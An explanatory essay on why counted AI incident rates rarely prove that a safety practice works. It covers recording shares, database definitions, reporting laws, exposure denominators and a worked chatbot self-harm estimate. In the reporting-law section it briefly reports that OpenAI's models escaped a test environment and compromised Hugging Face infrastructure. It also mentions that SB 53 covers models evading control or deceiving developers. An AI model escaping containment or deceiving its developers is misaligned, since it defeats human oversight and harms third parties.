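# Whether Counted AI Incident Rates Can Show That a Safety Practice Works

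## What an incident rate is and what it is asked to prove

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or, under looser definitions, to a near miss. An incident rate is the number of recorded incidents divided by a measure of how much people used the systems. Examples are crashes per million miles driven and harmful replies per million conversations. People increasingly want to use these rates to settle whether a safety practice works. The practice may be a law, a technical safeguard such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or a company's whole programme of testing and review.

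The claim is usually something like "Incidents fell after we adopted this safeguard." The safeguard deserves the credit only if several other things are also true. The company must have counted the same sort of event before and after. The fall must not be due to customers using the product less. An incident must have been equally likely to be recorded in both periods. Harm must not have been falling anyway, including at companies without the safeguard. And there must be enough incidents to rule out luck, which a drop from four to two does not do.

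### Three factors behind every count

Most of these conditions come down to one piece of arithmetic. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or decisions made. The harm rate is the number of true harms per unit of exposure. The recording share is the fraction of true harms that end up on file. Multiply them and the result is the recorded count, the number of incidents that a database, regulator or company holds for a period:

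recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording share

This is true by definition, so long as each entry on file stands for one real harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name the same three factors, and they complain that raw counts run them together. To compare two periods, divide the later one by the earlier one. Writing C for the recorded count, E for exposure, H for the harm rate and S for the recording share:

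C₂/C₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (H₂/H₁) × (S₂/S₁)

A safety practice is meant to lower H, the rate of harm per unit of exposure. A company that lost half its customers would also hurt fewer people, but only because exposure fell. So we need to estimate H₂/H₁, which equals the ratio of the counts divided by the ratio of the exposures and by the ratio of the recording shares.

Suppose a company records 40 incidents in a year, adds a safeguard, and records 60 the next year, while use triples from one million conversations to three million. A critic points out that recorded incidents rose 50%. The company answers that recorded incidents per conversation fell 50%, from 40 per million to 20 per million. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows how the rate of harm changed, because neither accounts for harms that went unrecorded.

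| Recording share, before and after | True harms | Harms per million conversations | Change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 10% | 400, then 600 | 400, then 200 | down 50% |
| 10%, then 25% | 400, then 240 | 400, then 80 | down 80% |
| 10%, then 5% | 400, then 1,200 | 400, then 400 | none |

If the company also introduced a better complaints form, and the recording share rose from 10% to 25%, the harm rate fell by 80%, so the safeguard looks much better than the company's own figure suggests. If the share fell from 10% to 5%, perhaps because staff grew tired of filing reports, the harm rate did not change. If the share fell below 5%, the product became more dangerous even though its incident rate halved. The company can get the 40, the 60 and the tripling from its own systems, but it will hardly ever know the recording share.

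Even if we knew how much the rate of harm per conversation had fallen, we would not know whether the safeguard caused the fall, because something else could have caused it.

### Where the counts come from

Most of the figures in public use come from databases built from news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020. Contributors send in articles, and human editors check them and merge articles about the same event into one entry. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence with the database that most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received by the time of their paper, 4,932 came from 123 named people.

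The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger collection with far less human labour. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. A hazard is an event or condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. In early December 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, about 630 more than in mid-November. Its subtitle, "Automated media discourse monitor", is accurate, since one hazard listed for 2 December consists of Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI might wipe out humanity. Another public collection, AIAAIC, includes controversies about AI and algorithms as well as incidents.

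Mandatory reporting, a legal duty to report defined events to an authority, produces a different sort of count. Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. For other AI systems, the duties are new and narrow. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but Mengesha and colleagues note that these reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to pool or publish them. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of leading developers, and only to catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. Neither requires public disclosure. Reports filed under SB 53 could not show, for example, whether the law had made chatbots safer for teenagers.

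Another source is companies' own logs of complaints, flagged conversations and internal investigations. Their great advantage is that the company also knows how much people use its product. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the company decides what to log and what to publish, and many organisations may log little. In a survey of business leaders reported in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, 8% of organisations reported any AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. The other 92% may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

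Mengesha and colleagues combine news databases and company figures in a worked case. They count US conversations in which a person seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and those in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimate that the conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so the harm rate fell by a little over 40%.

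Meanwhile, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor. A reader of either database would have concluded that chatbots were getting much worse. After the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories from the OECD entries, three distinct cases remained for 2025 and one for 2024.

Their framework classifies this result as "mitigating", meaning that harm per use is falling, which suggests that "existing safeguards are working". Their simulation gave that label a weight of about 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for a rising harm rate. The fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's published test results on difficult self-harm conversations, and the incident records contributed almost nothing. The researchers used the test results to work out rough rates of undesired responses for each successive default model (60% until July 2025,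 then 20%, then 8%), and applied those rates to every chatbot in the country. If OpenAI's tests are sound, they are decent evidence that its newer models handle these conversations better, but they are not an incident rate and provide little evidence about other companies' products.

### The yearly totals and how people quote them

Public debate mostly relies on raw incident counts, which are cruder than rates. According to Stanford HAI, the AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. The yearly totals are not final, since editors keep adding entries for past years.

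Sources interpret the rise from 233 to 362 in different ways. A United Nations University page cites it under a heading about trust failing to keep pace with AI's test scores, which treats it as a change in the harm rate. Help Net Security's trade-press article *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes it to greater exposure, as AI becomes more present in everyday settings. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article about earlier years of the same series, quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, who attributes part of the growth to closer media scrutiny, a change in the recording share. Any or all of these explanations could be right, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which. Santoro's (2026) *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* likewise notes that a doubling of reported harms could mean that systems are failing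 more often, that reporting or detection has improved, or that deployment has doubled.

The editors warn against reading too much into the pace of new entries. By Atherton's count, the database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, an increase of over a third. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of faked media around Kosovo's election had prompted a deliberate search back through the local press. At least fifteen of the new entries concern Kosovo, so a search focused on one small country raised the global figure. Atherton writes that such clusters "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred".

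Dividing by something does not necessarily help. The OECD remarks that incidents have gone down as a share of all AI news, which sounds reassuring until one notices that the denominator is news. A flood of articles about product launches and share prices would push that share down without making anybody safer. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AIID's entries by type, has a similar trap in it. The proportion of incidents put down to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Perhaps systems did become more reliable. But over the same years incidents involving generated video, voice and images grew to about half of the total, and that alone would shrink every other category's share. (The choice of a proper denominator is a subject of its own.)

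### Outcomes and processes

An incident count is meant to be an outcome measure, which measures the harm itself. A process measure records whether someone took a protective step, such as testing a model before release, having a human review a decision, or adopting a policy. The same Stanford HAI chapter includes both. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and the number of AI governance jobs grew by 17%. These process measures improved while recorded incidents rose.

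The incidents in the database don't show that the policies failed, because the surveyed businesses mostly didn't cause them. Many involve scammers with deepfakes. Nor does having a policy show that harm fell. Process measures are easy to collect and don't depend on journalists noticing incidents, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that the step they record prevents the harm it is meant to prevent. Santoro thinks insurers and courts will soon stop accepting process measures on their own, and wants healthcare in particular to move from "we followed protocols" to proving safety rates.

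OpenAI's figures on undesired responses fall between the two. A bad answer to a suicidal user is closer to harm than a policy document is, but most such answers presumably lead to no injury. Mengesha and colleagues define the bad answer itself as the harm, which makes harm countable but does not show how many people were injured.

### Measurement or learning

People disagree about whether incident reports can ever provide this sort of proof. Santoro is among those who think the problem is missing data. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and compare companies, because reporting is mandatory and the miles driven are known. On this view, other fields need the same mandatory reporting and exposure data. Sean McGregor, who launched the AIID, has also called for governments to collect safety statistics. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats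 Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports his argument that without them, even the most responsible company in a sector will take the blame for harm done by the least responsible.

The opposing camp holds that incident reports exist so that people can learn from them, and that using them to measure performance is a misuse. Many specialists in hospital safety came to this view after decades of trying to use reports that way. In AI, *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) takes aviation as the model of collective learning from failure. Specialist teams investigate aviation accidents at length and put the findings in a public database. A single well-investigated crash can change how every airline trains its pilots, and for that purpose it hardly matters what fraction of near misses went unreported. McGregor partly shares this view. In an August 2026 post on the AI Incident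 Database blog, he, Anastassia Kornilova and Atherton attribute the growing value of incident data to its use in preventing repeats.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that they do not need to know the recording share, because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out of the comparison. This is correct when S₂/S₁ in the equation above equals one. But a company that adopts a new safeguard will often introduce a new reporting form at the same time and tell its staff to use it, which can change the recording share.

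## Deciding what counts as an incident

A company's decision about what to include on a new reporting form can change its incident count even if the product and its users stay the same. If the old form covered any harmful or nearly harmful reply, and the new one covers only replies that harmed somebody, recorded incidents will drop on the day of the switch. Before comparing two periods, companies or databases, we need to know which events each one includes and what a single entry represents.

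### What the databases accept

The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), the editors' decision depends mostly on whether somebody alleges that an event meets the criteria. A general article about deepfakes and internet dating doesn't qualify, because it lacks a specific example. Neither does research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool an image classifier, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The editors file such reports separately as "issues", which are alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

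The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard, so it does not count a near miss as an incident, whereas the AIID does.

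The OECD's list is also broad enough that a developer illegally copying a novelist's books counts as an incident, as does a self-driving car hitting a cyclist. The OECD separates such cases by severity, on a scale that rises from hazard to serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health, or comparably grave harm of another type on the list.

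AIAAIC stands for "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". The collection can include public disputes about a system even when no one was injured, and failures of ordinary automation that few people would call AI.

None of these collections guarantees a fixed measure. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes the entry criteria as adaptive, with editors accepting or rejecting reports under a growing set of rules. This is a sensible way to collect failures while experts still disagree about what AI is, but it means that the totals for 2021 and 2025 were compiled under different rules.

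### What the laws require

Legal duties set a much higher bar. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report every "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms undefined or vague. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the definition excludes many harms that are serious by any common-sense reading.

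Whether an incident gets reported depends largely on the company's own judgement. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins also lists limits of ten days for deaths and two days for widespread infringements and disrupted infrastructure. Two companies with the same evidence could honestly disagree about whether a link is reasonably likely, and only one would report the incident.

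Official guidance can shift the threshold further without any change in the law. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft counts infringements of fundamental rights only when they are significant and large-scale. The Act has no such condition. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects one woman because of her sex, that is a serious incident under the plain wording of the Act but probably not under the draft guidance.

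The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. Digital Policy Alert's tracker of legal changes, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, therefore lists the duty as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. The AI Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Few reports therefore seem likely before December 2027.

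After that, the number should rise in steps as the duty covers more products and newer designs replace exempt ones. Some people will surely present the rise as a sign that AI has become more dangerous or that the Act has failed.

The same 2026 regulation changed who receives the reports. A company whose high-risk system runs on its own general-purpose model must now, with some exceptions, report incidents to the EU's AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Both will then have a record of the same incident, and anyone who adds the two sets of records together will count it twice.

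Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have a separate duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The piece also says that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file.

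California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The main category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by helping to make a weapon or by evading human control. The theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law will cover developers with annual revenue above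 $500 million.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Publication | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disrupted infrastructure | No duty to pool or publish reports | 2 August 2026, but most high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | No duty to pool or publish reports | August 2025 |
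| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Individual reports stay confidential; the state must produce an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No public disclosure requirement | 1 January 2027 |

It can be unclear whether reporting rules cover even a well-known incident. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026)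 uses the same incident to argue for stronger duties to share information.

The regimes differ partly because they serve different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that proposals for reporting systems have different and even conflicting goals. A state emergency office wants to hear about catastrophes quickly and has no use for reports of ten thousand bad replies, but someone testing whether a safeguard works may need those reports.

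### One event under seven rules

Suppose a leading American developer updates its chatbot in March 2027. For one night, the new version tells people who ask about a common heart drug that they can safely double the dose. Three thousand users receive this advice. Forty of them take the extra pills and feel ill, and one of the forty, a man in Lyon, spends a week in hospital. A local newspaper reports his case.

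| Source of the count | Would it count the event? |
|---|---|
| AIID | Yes, as an incident, once somebody submits the article |
| OECD monitor | Yes, as an incident, and arguably a serious one |
| AIAAIC | Almost certainly, given its broad scope |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably, if the model is in the systemic-risk class, since a week in hospital is serious harm to health |
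| California SB 53 | No, because the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold and the model was neither stolen nor out of control |
| New York RAISE Act | No, for much the same reasons |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had no reportable incidents in California or New York that year, and a critic using the AIID could truthfully say that it had one, but neither count would show that forty people fell ill.

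If nobody had taken the extra pills, the event would still fit the AIID's definition as a near harm, but the OECD would call it a hazard and the company would have nothing to report under Article 55. Even if sixty people had gone to hospital, the event probably wouldn't count under California's statute, because the statute doesn't cover catastrophes caused by bad medical advice.

### What one entry stands for

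The Lyon story contains one newspaper report, forty sick people and three thousand bad replies. Each is reasonable to count, but the counts can change by different amounts when safety improves. Suppose a safeguard had cut the bad replies from three thousand a night to thirty, and one of the thirty had still put somebody in hospital. Bad replies would have fallen by 99%, but the database would still have one entry.

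McGregor and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2022, when they expected generative AI to make the number of incidents rise very steeply. They introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as one already on file. Grouping variants keeps a database readable, but it makes the number of incidents a poor measure of how often a known failure recurs, which is usually what a safeguard is meant to change. The OECD's phrase "series of events" similarly allows one incident to be a single bad reply or a year of bad replies.

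Forms could fix part of this by asking how many people were affected. The common reporting framework from Perset and colleagues has an optional field for the numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected. Only seven of its 29 fields are mandatory, including the title, the description and the type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation responsible are also optional. Without them, nobody can work out whether an incident happened before or after a safeguard was introduced, or whether the system had the safeguard at all.

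The self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on whether one counts database entries or bad replies. They had a language model search the AIID for matching entries and estimate how many bad replies each one described. The two entries for 2024 each described one suicide, for a harm count of 2. The twelve for 2025 gave a harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025.

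Only six of those twelve concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give bad responses. The other three were composites, which are entries about a general pattern. One covered an American Psychological Association warning about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform for role-playing with invented characters. Another covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the third covered an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The OpenAI statement and the personas assessment account for nearly all of the tens of thousands.

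The OpenAI entry is an odd inclusion in the total. The researchers had set out to count bad replies, and a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has not necessarily received one. A company that did not publish such figures would have no entry of this kind.

Most of the OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 either concerned real cases of self-harm or the resulting lawsuits, or were composites. Three individual cases remained after the researchers' clean-up, with a harm count of four because one may be a murder-suicide or otherwise involve more than one victim. The table shows the results of each counting method for the same two years.

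| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms estimated from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Individual cases among the AIID entries | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Harms in those OECD cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |

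The individual cases grew threefold in both databases, which looks reassuring until one notices that they started from two cases and one.

Composites are still worth keeping. A single suicide that reaches the newspapers is easy to count, but a pattern affecting thousands of people in private may appear only as a composite. I would list composites separately, because adding them to individual cases produces a number that measures neither.

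### Why a written definition is not enough

A precise definition and trained staff may not be enough to settle what counts as an incident. English intensive care units had both when a patient-safety programme asked them to submit monthly figures on bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, the tubes that staff insert into a patient's large veins. *What Counts?*, a study by Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, examined how the units arrived at their figures. The researchers spent about 855 hours observing in 17 units, interviewed 93 people there, and conducted another 29 interviews by telephone.

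The units differed in how they applied the programme's rules on whom to include or exclude, and sometimes a single unit applied them inconsistently. They also set up different systems for collecting data and had different habits about sending blood samples to the laboratory. One unit could therefore count an infection that another would have left out.

*What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013), a post about the research, notes that infection rates had become a high-stakes measure tied to money and reputation, and that some people suspected healthcare workers of manipulating the data. The study found that deliberate manipulation did not explain the differences, which the title of a blog post about it describes as *Artless rather than artful variability* (2013). Honest differences are still a problem for anyone who relies on the figures, and they may be harder to audit than fraud because staff who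 read a rule differently all believe they are following it.

The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013), a report on the same research, concludes that the inconsistencies undermined comparisons between organisations and urges caution about attaching rewards or penalties to the results. A before-and-after comparison within one unit is more reliable, provided the same people keep counting in the same way. Practice also varied within units, so a change of staff could be enough to distort the comparison.

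Deciding whether a chatbot "failed to discourage" suicidal thoughts takes at least as much judgement as a hospital needs to decide whether a catheter caused an infection. When Mengesha and colleagues compared their language model's classifications with those of a human panel, the model disagreed with people about as much as the people disagreed with one another. They had too few data points to treat this as more than a sanity check. A company that publishes an incident rate could also publish how often two reviewers agree when they classify the same sample independently.

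### Fixing the question in advance

Mengesha and colleagues propose writing down a precise question before looking at any incidents. Their template, SORT, has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to be counted) and the timeframe. For the heart-drug example, the question could be: "When adult users ask this chatbot about the dose of a prescription drug, in how many conversations per calendar month does it recommend more than the licensed maximum?" The subject is conversations with adult users, and the opportunity is the question about a dose.

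The wording of the question shouldn't be too narrow. If it covers only teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, a search will find many near matches, such as cases involving adults or attempted suicides, and hardly any full matches. Mengesha and colleagues treat that pattern as a sign that the question needs revising. It should be revised before anybody knows which version makes the safeguard look good.

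A SORT question is not enough by itself. The self-harm study had one, and its AIID harm count still ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. The counting rule also has to cover duplicates, composites and safety tests, and specify whether an incident counts toward the year of the harm or the year of the news report. Otherwise, a lawsuit filed in 2025 over a death in 2024 can be counted in the wrong year, or in both.

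Once the rule is set, it should not change. As Mengesha and colleagues note, stable biases cancel out between periods only if the measurement protocol stays fixed. If a language model does the sorting, the protocol includes the model's version and instructions, because a newer model may classify some cases differently even if the written definition hasn't changed.

Sometimes the definition of an incident has to change, and earlier periods then need to be recounted under the new definition. Relias Media's *Are CR data accurate?*, an article about published hospital infection rates, reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its definition of central-line infections in January 2009. The most common type of case under the old definition, a single positive culture for a common group of bacteria in a patient who had a central line and received antibiotics, no longer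 counted. A hospital could therefore have reported fewer infections in 2009 than in 2008 without preventing any. Changes to US crash-reporting thresholds create the same problem for counts of self-driving car crashes.

Suppose a company records 200 incidents in one year under a rule that includes near misses. It then drops near misses from the rule and records 90 incidents the next year, an apparent fall of 55%. If recounting the first year under the new rule gives 100 incidents, the fall under the same rule is 10%.

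The company can do this recount only if it kept the original reports. Recounting is easy when the new rule is narrower, because the events to be removed are already on file. It is harder when the rule is wider, since staff may have discarded or never recorded events that now qualify. Keeping rejected reports, with the reasons for rejecting them, makes such a recount easier. If the old records are missing, the company can apply both rules for several months and publish both counts, marking a break in the series at the changeover.

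Nobody will be able to recount the EU's figures in this way when new groups of products come under Article 73, because there will be no earlier reports about those products. The fair comparison then is between the same types of system in successive years, leaving out the new products until they have a full year of reports.

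## Finding a measure of exposure

Once we have settled the counting rule, we still need a measure of exposure to divide the count by. For self-driving cars, the obvious choice is miles driven. Most other uses of AI have several plausible measures or none, and a company that can choose among several will often find one that makes its safeguard look good.

### The unit changes the answer

Santoro describes three possible measures of exposure for AI in health care. The finest is the model output, meaning every prediction, risk score or alert, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of these. The second is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system recommends something and a clinician responds. The coarsest is the patient encounter, which covers any visit or stay during which an AI system was active, however small its role.

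Suppose a hospital group attributes 30 harms to AI in one year and 36 in the next. Between the two years, it introduces a safety programme, and its software supplier switches on continuous background monitoring, which triples the number of outputs.

| Denominator | Number, year 1 then year 2 | Harms per million, year 1 then year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 6 million, then 18 million | 5, then 2 | down 60% |
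| AI-assisted decisions | 300,000, then 360,000 | 100, then 100 | none |
| Patient encounters | 60,000, then 60,000 | 500, then 600 | up 20% |

All three rates are correct. The rate per output fell because the software now generates millions of extra scores that nobody reads. The rate per encounter rose because clinicians now consult the system more often during each stay, so a patient faces more risk from it. If the programme was meant to make the system's advice safer, the relevant rate is the one per decision, which did not change.

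Each unit of exposure should carry a real chance of the harm in question, which rules out the unread scores. The safeguard should also not add or remove units. Suppose the hospital next installs a filter to suppress unreliable alerts. Outputs drop from 18 million to 3 million, and the number of patients harmed drops from 36 to 18. The rate per output still triples, from 2 per million to 6.

Encounters are easier to count. Hospitals can already approximate their number, but Santoro points out that most electronic health records do not flag which decisions involved AI. Better logging could identify those decisions, but it would not show that AI caused the bad outcomes, since patients also come to harm after decisions made without AI. Determining whether AI was the cause requires a comparison with unassisted care.

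The choice of unit also affects incident rates for chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The percentage of messages is a third as large, despite the broader definition, because even a person in crisis sends many ordinary messages. With 850 million weekly users, 0.15% is nearly 1.3 million people a week.

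### The chatbot estimate, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of self-harm conversations in the United States is the most careful public attempt to build a denominator for chatbot incident rates. It has four steps.

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Fill in the other months by drawing straight lines between the known figures.
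2. Scale up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic (about 75% at first, about 60% later), and keep the 18% of users who are in the US. The result is about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
3. Multiply by OpenAI's 0.15%. That is about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. Treating each as one conversation and adding up the months gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
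4. Multiply each month by the share of undesired responses from ChatGPT's default model: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. This gives 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Bad responses therefore went from 60% of relevant conversations to 33%, or about 0.56 of the former level.

The first three steps took most of the work but have almost no influence on that ratio. If the true share of users in crisis were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both the conversations and the bad responses would double, and the rate would not change. The same is true of the American share of users. The user figures matter only because they determine how much weight each month gets. If use grew steadily through 2025, about 45% of that year's relevant conversations happened by the end of July, 20% in August and September, and 35% after that. The fall in harm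 per conversation is the fall in the undesired share, averaged with those weights.

The incident databases only set a minimum for the calculation, because there can't be fewer harms than they record. Even the highest reading of the AI Incident Database's 2025 entries, about 110,000 harms, is too low to affect an estimate of 4 million.

### What the label "mitigating" means

Mengesha and colleagues sort results into four classes, according to whether use and harm per use are rising or falling.

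| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

A result is unclassifiable when either direction is too uncertain. The classes cover only direction. Chatbot self-harm counts as mitigating even though the estimated number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million.

To weight the classes, the study treats all four yearly totals as uncertain. It gives the harm totals an uncertainty factor of 2, so the true 2025 figure probably lies between 2 million and 8 million, and the exposure totals a factor of 1.5. A computer then draws thousands of random values from these ranges and classifies each draw. Harm per conversation falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by more than that in just under 14%. The difference between these two shares, a little under 70%, is the total weight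 given to the mitigating and escalating classes, and it is split between them in proportion to their shares of the draws. The result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

On the study's own assumptions, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is above 80%, not 58.6%. But the researchers have no formal rule for choosing the uncertainty factors and describe theirs as rough estimates. If they had used a factor of 1.5 for the harm totals, the weight on "mitigating" would have been about 79%. With a factor of 3, it would have been about 39%, behind "unclassifiable" at 49%.

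The simulation also draws the four totals independently, although the study calculated the harm totals from the exposure totals. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out. The remaining uncertainty is in the 60%, the 20% and the 8%.

### How well the fall holds up

Those three percentages come from test conversations that OpenAI picks because they are likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also counts a response as a failure if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines. The study was meant to count only responses that encourage suicidal thoughts or fail to discourage them, and a response can break the guidelines without doing either.

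In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much test results can differ from real use. They studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors. On a published set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash gave a direct answer 11% of the time. The researchers then screened 20,000 real conversations, and psychologists reviewed the doubtful ones. In three conversations, or 0.38% of those flagged by the screening, a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources.

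The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because answering a question directly is a different failure from omitting a helpline, and because the researchers tested the model without the separate safety classifier that protects users of the live product. Still, if ChatGPT's failure rate in real conversations were a tenth of its rate in tests, the estimate of 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 would fall to 240,000. The comparison between years would be valid only if the tests overstated the failure rate by the same factor in both.

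The size of the fall depends heavily on the drop from 60% to 20% in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. Outside evidence for that drop is poor. Futurism reported on tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which the August version of GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and did worse than GPT-4o.

The October update has better support. OpenAI estimates that the update and other new safeguards cut non-compliant responses by 65% in actual use. Clinicians who compared answers to hard cases found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows smaller gains between the August and October versions. Failures fell by 47% (from 12.6% to 6.7%) on a test about users' intent to harm themselves, and by 44% (from 19.5% to 11%) on one about requests for instructions. The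 estimate assumes a 60% fall.

The table shows how the yearly comparison changes under different assumptions, using the 45%, 20% and 35% weights and keeping the 2024 figure at 60%.

| Assumption about 2025 | Average undesired share | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Published shares of 60%, 20% and 8% | 34% | down 44% |
| Same shares for ChatGPT, but other chatbots have 40% of use from August and stay at 60% | 44% | down 26% |
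| No gain in August, then a 65% cut in October | 46% | down 23% |
| No gain in August, then 52% below GPT-4o from October | 49% | down 18% |

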